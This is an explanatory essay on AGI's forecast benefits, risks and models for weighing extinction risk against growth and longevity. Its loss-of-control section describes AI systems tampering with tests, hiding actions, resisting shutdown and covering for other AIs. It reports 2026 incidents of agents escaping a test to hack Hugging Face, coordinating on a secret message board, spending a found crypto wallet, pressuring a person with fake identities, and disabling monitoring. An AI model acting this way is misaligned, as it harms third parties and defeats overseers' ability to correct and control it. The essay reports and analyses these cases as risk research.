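These are good reasons to expect a delay, but they are less convincing for the late 2040s. By then, the economy in the rapid scenario would have had 15 years or more to adopt machines that outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The economists would have to believe either that the remaining tasks are very important or that society would resist automation for a long time. Both are possible, and the wide ranges in the table suggest that respondents were far from sure. Only about 3% of the experts the organisers contacted completed the survey, so the sample is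 less representative than its size suggests. The organisers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region, but this can't correct for differences in beliefs about AI between those who responded and those who didn't.

### Longer lives, but not happier ones

Growth figures leave out much of what people value. Conversable Economist argues that gains in health could matter more than growth, especially if AI gave the average living person several more decades of healthy life.

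LEAP asked its panel about such benefits between 16 June and 7 July 2026, and the results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would be a major cause of the fall in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep these death rates high. Some thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

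Life expectancy in the United States is now 79. The median expert forecast for 2100 was 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. That ten-year difference would be a huge benefit, but the experts were far more cautious than Amodei, who thinks a lifespan of 150 is possible within a decade of powerful AI. They were also forecasting a national average, which would lag behind the best available medicine if many people couldn't afford it.

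The median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The panel expected smaller gains for developing economies. All these comparisons between slow and rapid progress are conditional forecasts, so they don't isolate the effect of AI.

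The panel expected almost no change in how satisfied people are with their lives. In a Gallup poll that asks people around the world to rate their lives from 0 to 10, the global average was 5.44 in 2025. Most median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, whatever the pace of AI progress, and none was above 6.1. Forecasters noted that the average had barely moved in over a decade, despite the COVID-19 pandemic and high inflation. Those who expected flat or lower scores also thought that the new wealth would not reach most people and that AI could leave many without a sense of purpose. O'Neill and colleagues cite a more general claim from post-growth economists, who oppose the pursuit of growth in rich countries, that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people's needs are met.

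The stable trend is decent evidence against a large jump by 2040, though nothing in recent history compares to ending most serious diseases. People could also benefit greatly even if the score stayed flat. If Americans lived to 95 instead of 85 and rated their lives as they do now, each would gain ten years that they found just as satisfying.

### What has shown up so far

The measured effects of AI are much smaller than the optimists' forecasts. The American economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year between 2021 and 2025, and total factor productivity grew by about 1% in 2025. Karger and colleagues found mixed evidence of effects on young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and concluded that any effect on the whole economy was still hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Those figures predate the more capable models of 2026. They are consistent with Acemoglu's forecast, but also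 with the early years of a technology that takes decades to spread.

People who use AI may already benefit in ways that output figures miss. LEAP's median expert predicted that American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. This is a forecast of a survey result, and a minority of very heavy users probably raises the average.

The evidence for benefits is stronger in science. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024, and METR's estimate suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. It's too early to expect much effect on health statistics, because a drug that AI helped design in 2026 would still have to go through trials and reach patients before it could lower a country's death rate.

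## How could AGI leave humanity worse off?

People could lose control of AGI, use it to hurt others, or become unnecessary to their governments and economies. AI agents broke into real computer systems several times in 2026, which makes the first two dangers more credible. The evidence that any of the three would end in catastrophe is still indirect.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual argument for expecting this starts with how companies train AI. Developers reward a system for scoring well on tasks, so it learns whatever behaviour earns a high score, which may not be what they intended. For example, a system rewarded when a program passes its tests might learn to tamper with the tests. Whatever goal a system has learned, more computing power will usually help it and human interference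 will usually hinder it. A sufficiently capable system might therefore hide what it is doing and resist being shut down.

Suppose a company handed most of its research to such systems, including the job of monitoring other AIs. The systems could cover up one another's misbehaviour and build successors with the same faults. The company would see only good results and give them more computers and more responsibility. If governments and armies also came to rely on the systems before anyone noticed, shutting the systems down might be impossible. Humanity could lose control in this way without going extinct. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an account by Bales in which AI systems might rule people directly, leave them unable to get what they want, or make the decisions that settle humanity's future.

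### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that work through a task with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, and had relaxed their safeguards because it thought the test environment was isolated. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating and concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

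Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes similar cases at other companies:

| Whose AI | What it did | How the public found out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face detected an intrusion, and OpenAI later said its AI was responsible |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June | Australia's prime minister announced it in September |
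| Anthropic | Hacked three organisations during security tests | Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 test runs and disclosed the cases in July |
| Google | Hacked three companies in May | Google confirmed it in September after a newspaper's inquiry |
| Meta | Hacked another company during a security test | Meta disclosed it in August |

Two other cases are more worrying in some ways. *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), from the Romanian news site Financiarul, describes an OpenAI model that found a cryptocurrency wallet in June and used it to buy something its task required. In its written reasoning, the model questioned whether it had permission, then justified the purchase partly by assuming that the owner had abandoned the money. In the other case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software. Anthropic found it very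 difficult to divert the model from this attack, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

These cases show that current agents sometimes ignore the limits people set, and that their makers can take months to notice. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's public list happened in May or June, but the company identified or published them months later. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Serious incidents may still be rare. Anthropic's review found one hacked organisation for every 47,000 test runs, though the rate could be much higher among agents with open internet access.

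Some critics think the companies are the real problem. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic engineering would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. She says these models lack autonomy and intent, and thinks talk of either lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its product look powerful. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, similarly questions a podcaster's description of the agents as "AI civilisations".

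Khlaaf is probably right that a properly isolated test would have stopped the attack. But while poor isolation explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain why they then attacked another company. The argument for loss of control also requires only that a system keep working around whatever blocks it, as these agents did, even if it has no drives like a person's.

The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has suggested a cause that doesn't involve such drives. If the program that scores an agent's work misses the cheating, the agent gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat next time. Companies could reduce this problem by scoring work more carefully. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions. But according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported that agents working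 inside the company could disable monitoring, and later that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

California's attorney general cited both findings when he sued OpenAI in November. He also alleges that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI reported these cases itself, they are not confirmed cyberattacks, and no court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI responds that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge.

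None of these incidents shows an AI system seeking lasting power. The agents were working on tests or other tasks, and the known attacks ended. A more capable system might better understand what its developers want, but it would also be better at hiding what it does. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, so six days were probably not enough to answer those questions.

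Other sceptics expect people to stay in charge because AI will change society slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, summarises their view that people and organisations will keep control, and that human work will increasingly consist of controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. If they are right about the pace, people could correct each failure before the next generation of systems spreads. OpenAI's decision in September to delay GPT-6.1 Astra because of unauthorised behaviour partly supports their view, though it would be more reassuring if the companies had noticed the earlier incidents sooner.

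### Misuse

Misuse can cause a disaster even if AI does exactly what its users ask. Very few people would kill on a huge scale if they could, and few of them have the skill. AI could make the skill much more common. To use invented numbers, suppose one person in a million would release a deadly virus, and 30,000 people know how to make one. The expected number of people with both the will and the knowledge is 0.03. If AI gave the same knowledge to 30 million people, that number would rise to 30.

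The main objection is that making a virus takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill as well as knowledge. But in this example, even if these obstacles stopped 99 of every 100 newly informed attackers, about 0.3 would remain, ten times as many as before. How much difference AI makes therefore depends on how many attackers these obstacles stop, which is hard to judge from an AI's answers to biology questions.

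In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to choose their top three concerns for the next five years from 24 kinds of risk. The experts chose weapons and cyberattacks most often, at 26.8%. This is only weak evidence about biological attacks, because the category also covers malware and autonomous weapons, and includes both national weapons programmes and lone amateurs.

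The evidence about cyberattacks is more direct. The Hugging Face attack shows more about misuse than about loss of control. Whatever made the agents attack, they found a previously unknown security flaw and used it against a real company, and a criminal who got hold of a similar system without its safeguards could ask it to do the same.

Reported losses from cybercrime in the United States had already grown from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert predicted losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The experts gave a one-in-four chance of losses of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid. Many forecasters expected AI-assisted deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scams, to cause much of the increase.

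A loss of $70 billion would be well under 1% of what the American economy produces in a year. People can also repair software, recover from fraud and use AI to find security flaws before criminals do. These are good reasons to think most cybercrime will remain manageable. They are less reassuring about an attack that shuts down a power grid in winter, and they don't apply to a virus that spreads faster than anyone can develop a vaccine.

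### Gradual disempowerment

Humanity could also lose its influence without an attack or takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people largely because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour, so businesses need people as both customers and workers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

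Competition could remove companies' and governments' need for people. A company that insisted on human decisions might lose business to one that let faster AI make them, and governments would face similar pressure in war and administration. As AI took over more work, governments would collect more of their taxes from AI profits and less from wages. A general strike would barely slow a country where people did only 5% of the work. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse to fire on a crowd, so a small group could seize power more easily.

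Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to write laws that few people understood. Culture could also drift away from human interests. In the past, a movement that destroyed its own followers usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading a harmful ideology without any human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain prosperous but no longer decide where the economy or the law is heading. In their more extreme outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. Early wage growth could be misleading, because in one simplified model wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

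The main evidence is an analogy with rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, repeats the analogy but wrongly claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens and gives them little political power, so it is closer to the milder outcome. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive this kind of income. But a government with AGI might not need workers, officials and soldiers, as Norway's still does.

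*How to Count AIs* (2026) objects that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Governments could also tax AI and support people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve the economic problem by making people even more dependent on the state. The government could threaten to stop the payments, and people living on them would have no taxes to withhold in response.

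Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He says they consider feedback that worsens the problem but ignore feedback that would slow it down. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise and demand new laws long before AI makes them powerless. Jedlička doesn't think this makes the future safe, because the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause serious conflict.

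Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they think that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they had any effect. The tobacco example also supports Jedlička's view, though, since many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the industry's money.

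People may have some time to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, so depending on AI would not be enough to disempower them permanently. They would also have to lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that AGI would weaken people's bargaining power, but their case that the loss would be permanent is much less certain.

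### How likely a catastrophe is

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, LEAP asked its panel how likely it is that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. With today's population, that would be over 800 million people. The median expert forecasts were:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
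| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15% by 2100 if progress is rapid. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in that case, and roughly 30% if progress is slow. These forecasts exclude gradual disempowerment that kills few people and include disasters from which humanity could recover, so they don't measure the same thing as AI Impacts' question about extinction or permanent loss of power.

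Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Some smaller disaster seems likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, while the median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by then. These forecasts include events far smaller than the end of civilisation, since a single plane crash can kill 50 people.

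Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They thought deliberate human use of AI as a weapon was less likely.

Saeri and colleagues' figures look much more alarming. Their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies take no new precautions. The highest average estimates were 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The experts estimated that practical, cost-effective precautions would reduce both to about 12%, and the risk from AI with the wrong goals from about 17% to 9%.

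But here an event counts as "catastrophic" if it kills more than a million people, causes more than $100 billion in financial losses, or does comparable damage to something like democracy. The death threshold is roughly 800 times lower than LEAP's, and $100 billion is about five times the cybercrime losses reported in the United States in 2025.

The figures may also be too high for other reasons. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists in AI risk, who rated only the risks they knew well and may worry about them more than other people do. Each expert spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts may have left a few points on the worst level out of caution, which could help explain why none of the 24 averages fell below 5%, even with precautions. Over three rounds, the experts could read one another's reasons and revise their answers, but this can't correct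 a bias that most of them share.

Some sceptics reject all such probabilities because there are no past AGIs from which to calculate them. Saeri and colleagues partly agree, describing their figures as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies. They also found more disagreement about risks with no historical record, such as AI with the wrong goals, than about familiar ones such as cybercrime. This is a good reason both not to make much of the difference between 5% and 10% and to distrust anyone who is certain that the risk is negligible.

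Some of the nearer forecasts can soon be checked. The median LEAP expert predicted that reported American cybercrime losses in 2026 would be $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. An accurate forecast would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that the same experts can foresee a catastrophe in 2100.

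## Can the gains and the risks be weighed in one calculation?

Economists can compare faster growth with a risk of extinction if they measure both by how much people value consumption and being alive. In the best-known model of this kind, the right policy ranges from never switching the AI on to accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. The range is wide because the result depends on a few assumptions that are hard to check, especially how much extra wealth benefits people who are already rich.

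### A gamble with everyone's life

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from the price people put on staying alive. A typical estimate for a 40-year-old American is $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

Economists call the value that people get from their lives utility. Let death have a utility of 0 and present life a utility of v = 6, in units where a 1% rise in today's consumption adds 0.01. Now suppose AI makes everyone's consumption g times as high with probability 1 − π, and kills everyone with probability π. If utility grows with the logarithm of consumption, the gamble is worth taking when

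(1 − π)(v + ln g) ≥ v, or π ≤ ln g / (v + ln g).

For a tenfold rise in consumption, ln g is about 2.3, so the highest acceptable risk is 2.3/8.3, or about 28%. For a thousandfold rise, it is 54%.

Those high limits come from the logarithm, which makes every doubling of consumption equally valuable. A doubling adds 0.69 to utility whether it takes someone from one car to two or from 500 cars to 1,000. Economists describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value with a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If it is 2, the first doubling adds 0.5, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125. However rich people become, all the doublings together add less than 1. The limit is then

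π ≤ (1 − 1/g) / (v + 1 − 1/g),

which is 13% for a tenfold rise and can never exceed 1/7, or about 14%. People already get most of the value of their lives from being alive at today's standard of living, so they have much more to lose than to gain. As Jones (2025) puts it in a set of slides, nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV.

Growiec and Prettner point out in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, revised April 2026) that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. Jones also finds the logarithmic version unappealing, because the promise of infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. But the risk-aversion estimates come from ordinary economic choices. No one has observed how people choose when they are 50 times richer than today's Americans, or when the whole species is at stake.

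### How long to run a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, an AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. (He made up the 1% for illustration.) Society can switch the AI off at any point and keep the gains. At first, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year adds 0.10 to utility and carries an expected loss of 1% of 6, or 0.06, so society should continue. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption. Society should stop when the ratio reaches ten, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

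| Relative risk aversion | Best time to run the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 0.12 from the start, and society should never switch the AI on, whichever row of the table is right. Current knowledge of AI risk is too limited to distinguish 1% a year from 2%, and that uncertainty alone means a government can't use the model to decide what to do.

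### What changes if AI lengthens lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate may also halve. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

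| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

With a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk, half the 1/7 limit in the simple gamble. The limit is lower because people who refuse the AI still get richer by 2% a year, so they give up less by refusing.

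Longer lives make such a difference because they don't lose their value as people get richer. Someone who dies of cancer loses the same thing as someone killed by AI, so a society can reasonably accept some risk of death from AI to remove a larger risk of death from disease. In Jones's model, halving the death rate raises the discounted value of all lives by a third even if consumption never changes, which alone would justify a 25% risk from AI.

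However, Jones assumes that people would live to 200 on average. The LEAP experts expected a life expectancy of 95 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. If the death rate falls in the same proportion and their 5% growth forecast for rapid progress holds permanently, Jones's formula puts the limit on acceptable risk at about 8% when risk aversion is 2 and about 7% when it is 3. This attributes the whole difference between the two scenarios to AI. On these numbers, someone who accepts the AI researchers' median risk of 10% should still reject the gamble, while someone who puts the risk at 5% should take it.

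### Whose gains and whose risk

The calculation so far assumes that everyone who faces the risk also shares the gains. Suppose instead that only one person in ten gets the tenfold rise in consumption and everyone else's consumption stays the same. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk falls from 13% to 1.5%. Even at 1.5%, nine people in ten would be risking their lives for no benefit.

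Jones notes that poorer people have more reason to gamble. In the simple gamble with a risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a 26% risk for a tenfold rise, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 6%. But the same formula puts the utility of life at zero for anyone who consumes a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This is absurd, because billions of people live on less than that and still value their lives.

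Growiec and Prettner make roughly the opposite assumption. Their results imply that life has no value at about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, which is too little for anyone to survive on. If people discount the future by 3% a year and AI raises growth to 30%, they find that society should accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction when risk aversion is 1, but only 0.28% when it is 1.5 and about 0.001% when it is 2. That last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's limits for the same risk aversion, mainly because the two models assume different levels of consumption at which life has no value. Any single figure for acceptable risk from this literature therefore depends on an assumption about how bad a life must be before it is worth nothing.

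Valuing a life at $10 million is also a problem, because such values come from how people deal with small dangers, for example by paying $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. It doesn't follow that they would accept $10 million to die, and nobody would be left to compensate after an extinction. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk.

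Consent is harder to fit into the formula. A doctor shouldn't secretly give a patient a risky drug, even if its expected benefit is large. Jones's model has a social planner who chooses for everyone, and it assumes that society can make a collective decision about AI, which the forum post *modifying jones ai dilemma model* calls "a big if!" Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually high tolerance of risk, and that competition could push them to take the gamble anyway. Jones also wonders whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse. If their risk aversion matches the first row of his table and the public's matches the second, entrepreneurs would accept seven times as much risk as the public in exchange for 10% growth.

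### Future people

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower Jones's limit. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the limit at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when he discounts the future less, and approaches zero as discounting disappears. This is because extinction would destroy an enormous future, while wealth adds only a limited amount to each life in it. But if AI also halves the death rate, less discounting raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future people would live longer too.

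The 91% figure depends on a lower death rate making the population grow faster forever, which is an odd feature of the model. Jones therefore gives a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting. In that example, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high. All these figures are based on the impersonal view and leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones mentions and Nick Bostrom has modelled.

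### Outcomes between paradise and extinction

A choice between great wealth and extinction leaves out most of what could happen. Growiec and Prettner consider AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people, and ask four questions about it:

- Does it arrive?
- Does it take over the important decisions?
- If so, do its goals conflict with human welfare?
- If they don't at first, does it resist correction when a problem appears later?

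If p₁ to p₄ are the chances that each answer is yes, the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives about a 19% risk of catastrophe. The risk is roughly the same if such AI is certain to arrive, has a 30% chance of taking over, and then has a 30% chance of bad goals and a 50% chance of resisting correction. But the chance that the AI arrives and people stay in charge is 25% in the first case and 70% in the second. Two people who agree on the risk of catastrophe can therefore disagree about whether the gamble is worthwhile.

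Failures short of extinction also affect the calculation. Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction, a 65% chance of a tenfold rise in consumption, and a 30% chance that people survive but are as badly off as if their consumption had halved. With a risk aversion of 2, expected utility is 0.65 × 6.9 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.985, slightly below the 6 that people have now. The gamble would be acceptable if the 5% risk of extinction were the only danger, but the chance of a worse life makes it a bad one. It is also far from clear that a loss of freedom or political influence can be expressed as a fall in consumption.

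Even an AI that cares about people would have to decide what counts as a good outcome. Growiec and Prettner point out that maximising total welfare could lead to a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Maximising average welfare could lead the AI to keep the population small, perhaps by killing people.

### Why private investors may take too much risk

Jones's planner counts every death, but an AI company doesn't have to. Suppose 100 firms share an economy equally, and one of them can make $10 million from a project that raises the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The expected damage is $100 million, of which the firm bears $1 million. The firm therefore gains $9 million from a project that leaves society as a whole $90 million worse off.

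*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) builds this problem into a model of the whole economy. In the model, companies let AI agents control computing power, and the agents use some of it for unauthorised tasks, such as passing a test without doing the intended work. The more computing power they divert, the likelier a disaster that destroys part of the economy's output. Each investor has too little effect on that probability to take it into account, so together they may build too much AI. Under Pinter's conditions, a small coordinated cut would make people better off.

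Markets also provide some protection. When agents divert computing power, companies hire fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so the agents, which partly value profit, have a reason to do more of it. In an example with two industries, this effect is strong enough to reverse the conclusion. More AI in the production of consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so the software industry's agents do more useful work, total diversion falls, and people gain. A tax on AI could therefore help in one industry and do harm in another.

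Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values and found little diversion and little extra danger from the shared risk, at least for now. This is weak evidence, because AI models have no special knowledge of how often they will misbehave in future. The economic model also measures lost output rather than extinction, though investors would have the same reason to ignore their effect on a larger shared risk.

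*Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes two more harms that individuals ignore. People who rely on AI become less able to check its work, and everyone else depends on those checks. Users also compete with one another, so each has a reason to keep using AI heavily even if all would prefer to use less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* recommends liability rules that would make companies pay when unverified AI causes harm. Such rules could work well for ordinary accidents, but no company could pay for a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

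### Paying to reduce the risk

Society could also build the AI and spend money on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1% and that spending could remove at most half of it. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Adding future people equal in number to the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

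Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

In this model, a higher risk justifies more spending. If the initial risk is 2%, the best amount rises to 23.2% of GDP. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) looks at patience and reaches the opposite conclusion, that people who see more danger want to invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction. People who care about their descendants can plan beyond their own deaths because their children will still benefit, but extinction removes that reason to plan. In a population of constant size, a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% means that a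 benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value, while a risk of 1% reduces this to about 60%.

Growiec and Prettner allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure will lower the risk. The exception is large because Jones's model assumes that people know how well safety spending works. The paradox is most relevant when people doubt that such spending works at all, so warnings about extinction will probably do more good if they come with a credible plan to lower the risk.

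### Deciding without a calculation

Defenders of the method can accept most of these objections and reply that any decision about AGI implies a trade-off, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a government would build AGI at a 5% risk of extinction but not at a 20% risk. If it is consistent, it must think that success would add between about 5% and 25% to the value of people's lives. Writing down that estimate lets others judge whether it is reasonable.

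Countries have made such choices before. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. With GDP per person at about $85,000, that comes to roughly $1.1 million per life saved if the response removed the whole risk, and more if it removed only part. Americans never agreed on that price, and Jones doesn't claim that it was the right one.

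This is a good reply to people who reject numbers because they are uncertain, since deciding without numbers is no less uncertain. It is less convincing against the objection about consent. Someone could accept the estimated benefits and still think that a company has no right to expose others to a 5% risk of death. But she would still need to decide how small a risk companies may impose, because a rule against any risk would also forbid driving and flying.

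## Would it be better if AGI arrived later?

If AGI would greatly lengthen lives, people alive today could gain from waiting a few years for a safer version, but probably not from waiting several decades, because too many of them would die first. Much longer delays look reasonable if future generations are counted too. In either case, delay helps only if it makes AGI safer. AI companies and politicians have been arguing about how to achieve that since September 2026.

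### A risky operation

The best-known argument against a long delay comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to the risk of extinction. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering surgery, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient, but so will the disease, and about 170,000 people already die every day.

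His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07%. People who faced that risk every year would live for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

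(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

At a risk of 97%, the case for AGI depends almost entirely on a 3% chance of an enormously long life. The threshold is much lower if AGI extends life by less. Bostrom also considers a case where people would have 60 years left instead of 1,400, and the formula then gives 33%. If AGI added only ten years, the difference LEAP's experts expected between slow and rapid progress, the threshold would be 20%.

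### The price of waiting a year

Delaying AGI might also make it safer, just as postponing surgery might let a patient find a better surgeon. Suppose AGI carries a 10% risk of killing everyone, survivors would share equally in its benefits, and those benefits would be far greater than anything people enjoy while they wait. At 170,000 deaths a day, a little over 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. A year's delay would deprive those people of their chance at the benefits, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.63 percentage points. The figure is below 0.7 because the people who die would have had only a 90% chance of benefiting anyway.

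To be justified, a ten-year delay would have to bring the risk down from 10% to about 3.4%. After 15 years, a tenth of the people alive today would have died, so even perfectly safe AGI would come too late to justify the wait. The actual limit is somewhat shorter than 15 years, because the death rate among today's population will rise as it ages.

The best length of delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table applies the same calculation to a risk that starts at 10% and falls by a fixed percentage each year. Its last column uses the death rate in Bostrom's models, which give everyone the same yearly chance of dying. With an average of 40 years left to live, that chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%.

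| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if 0.7% of people die each year | Best wait if 2.5% die each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% (from 10% to 9.5% in the first year) | None | None |
| 10% | 4.5 years | None |
| 20% | 5.3 years | None |
| 50% | 3.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 90% | 1.5 years | 1 year |

Waiting achieves too little if safety research makes little progress, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast. Bostrom finds the same pattern. In his models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. But the models assume a yearly death rate of 2.5%, more than three times the real one, so they probably overstate the harm of short delays.

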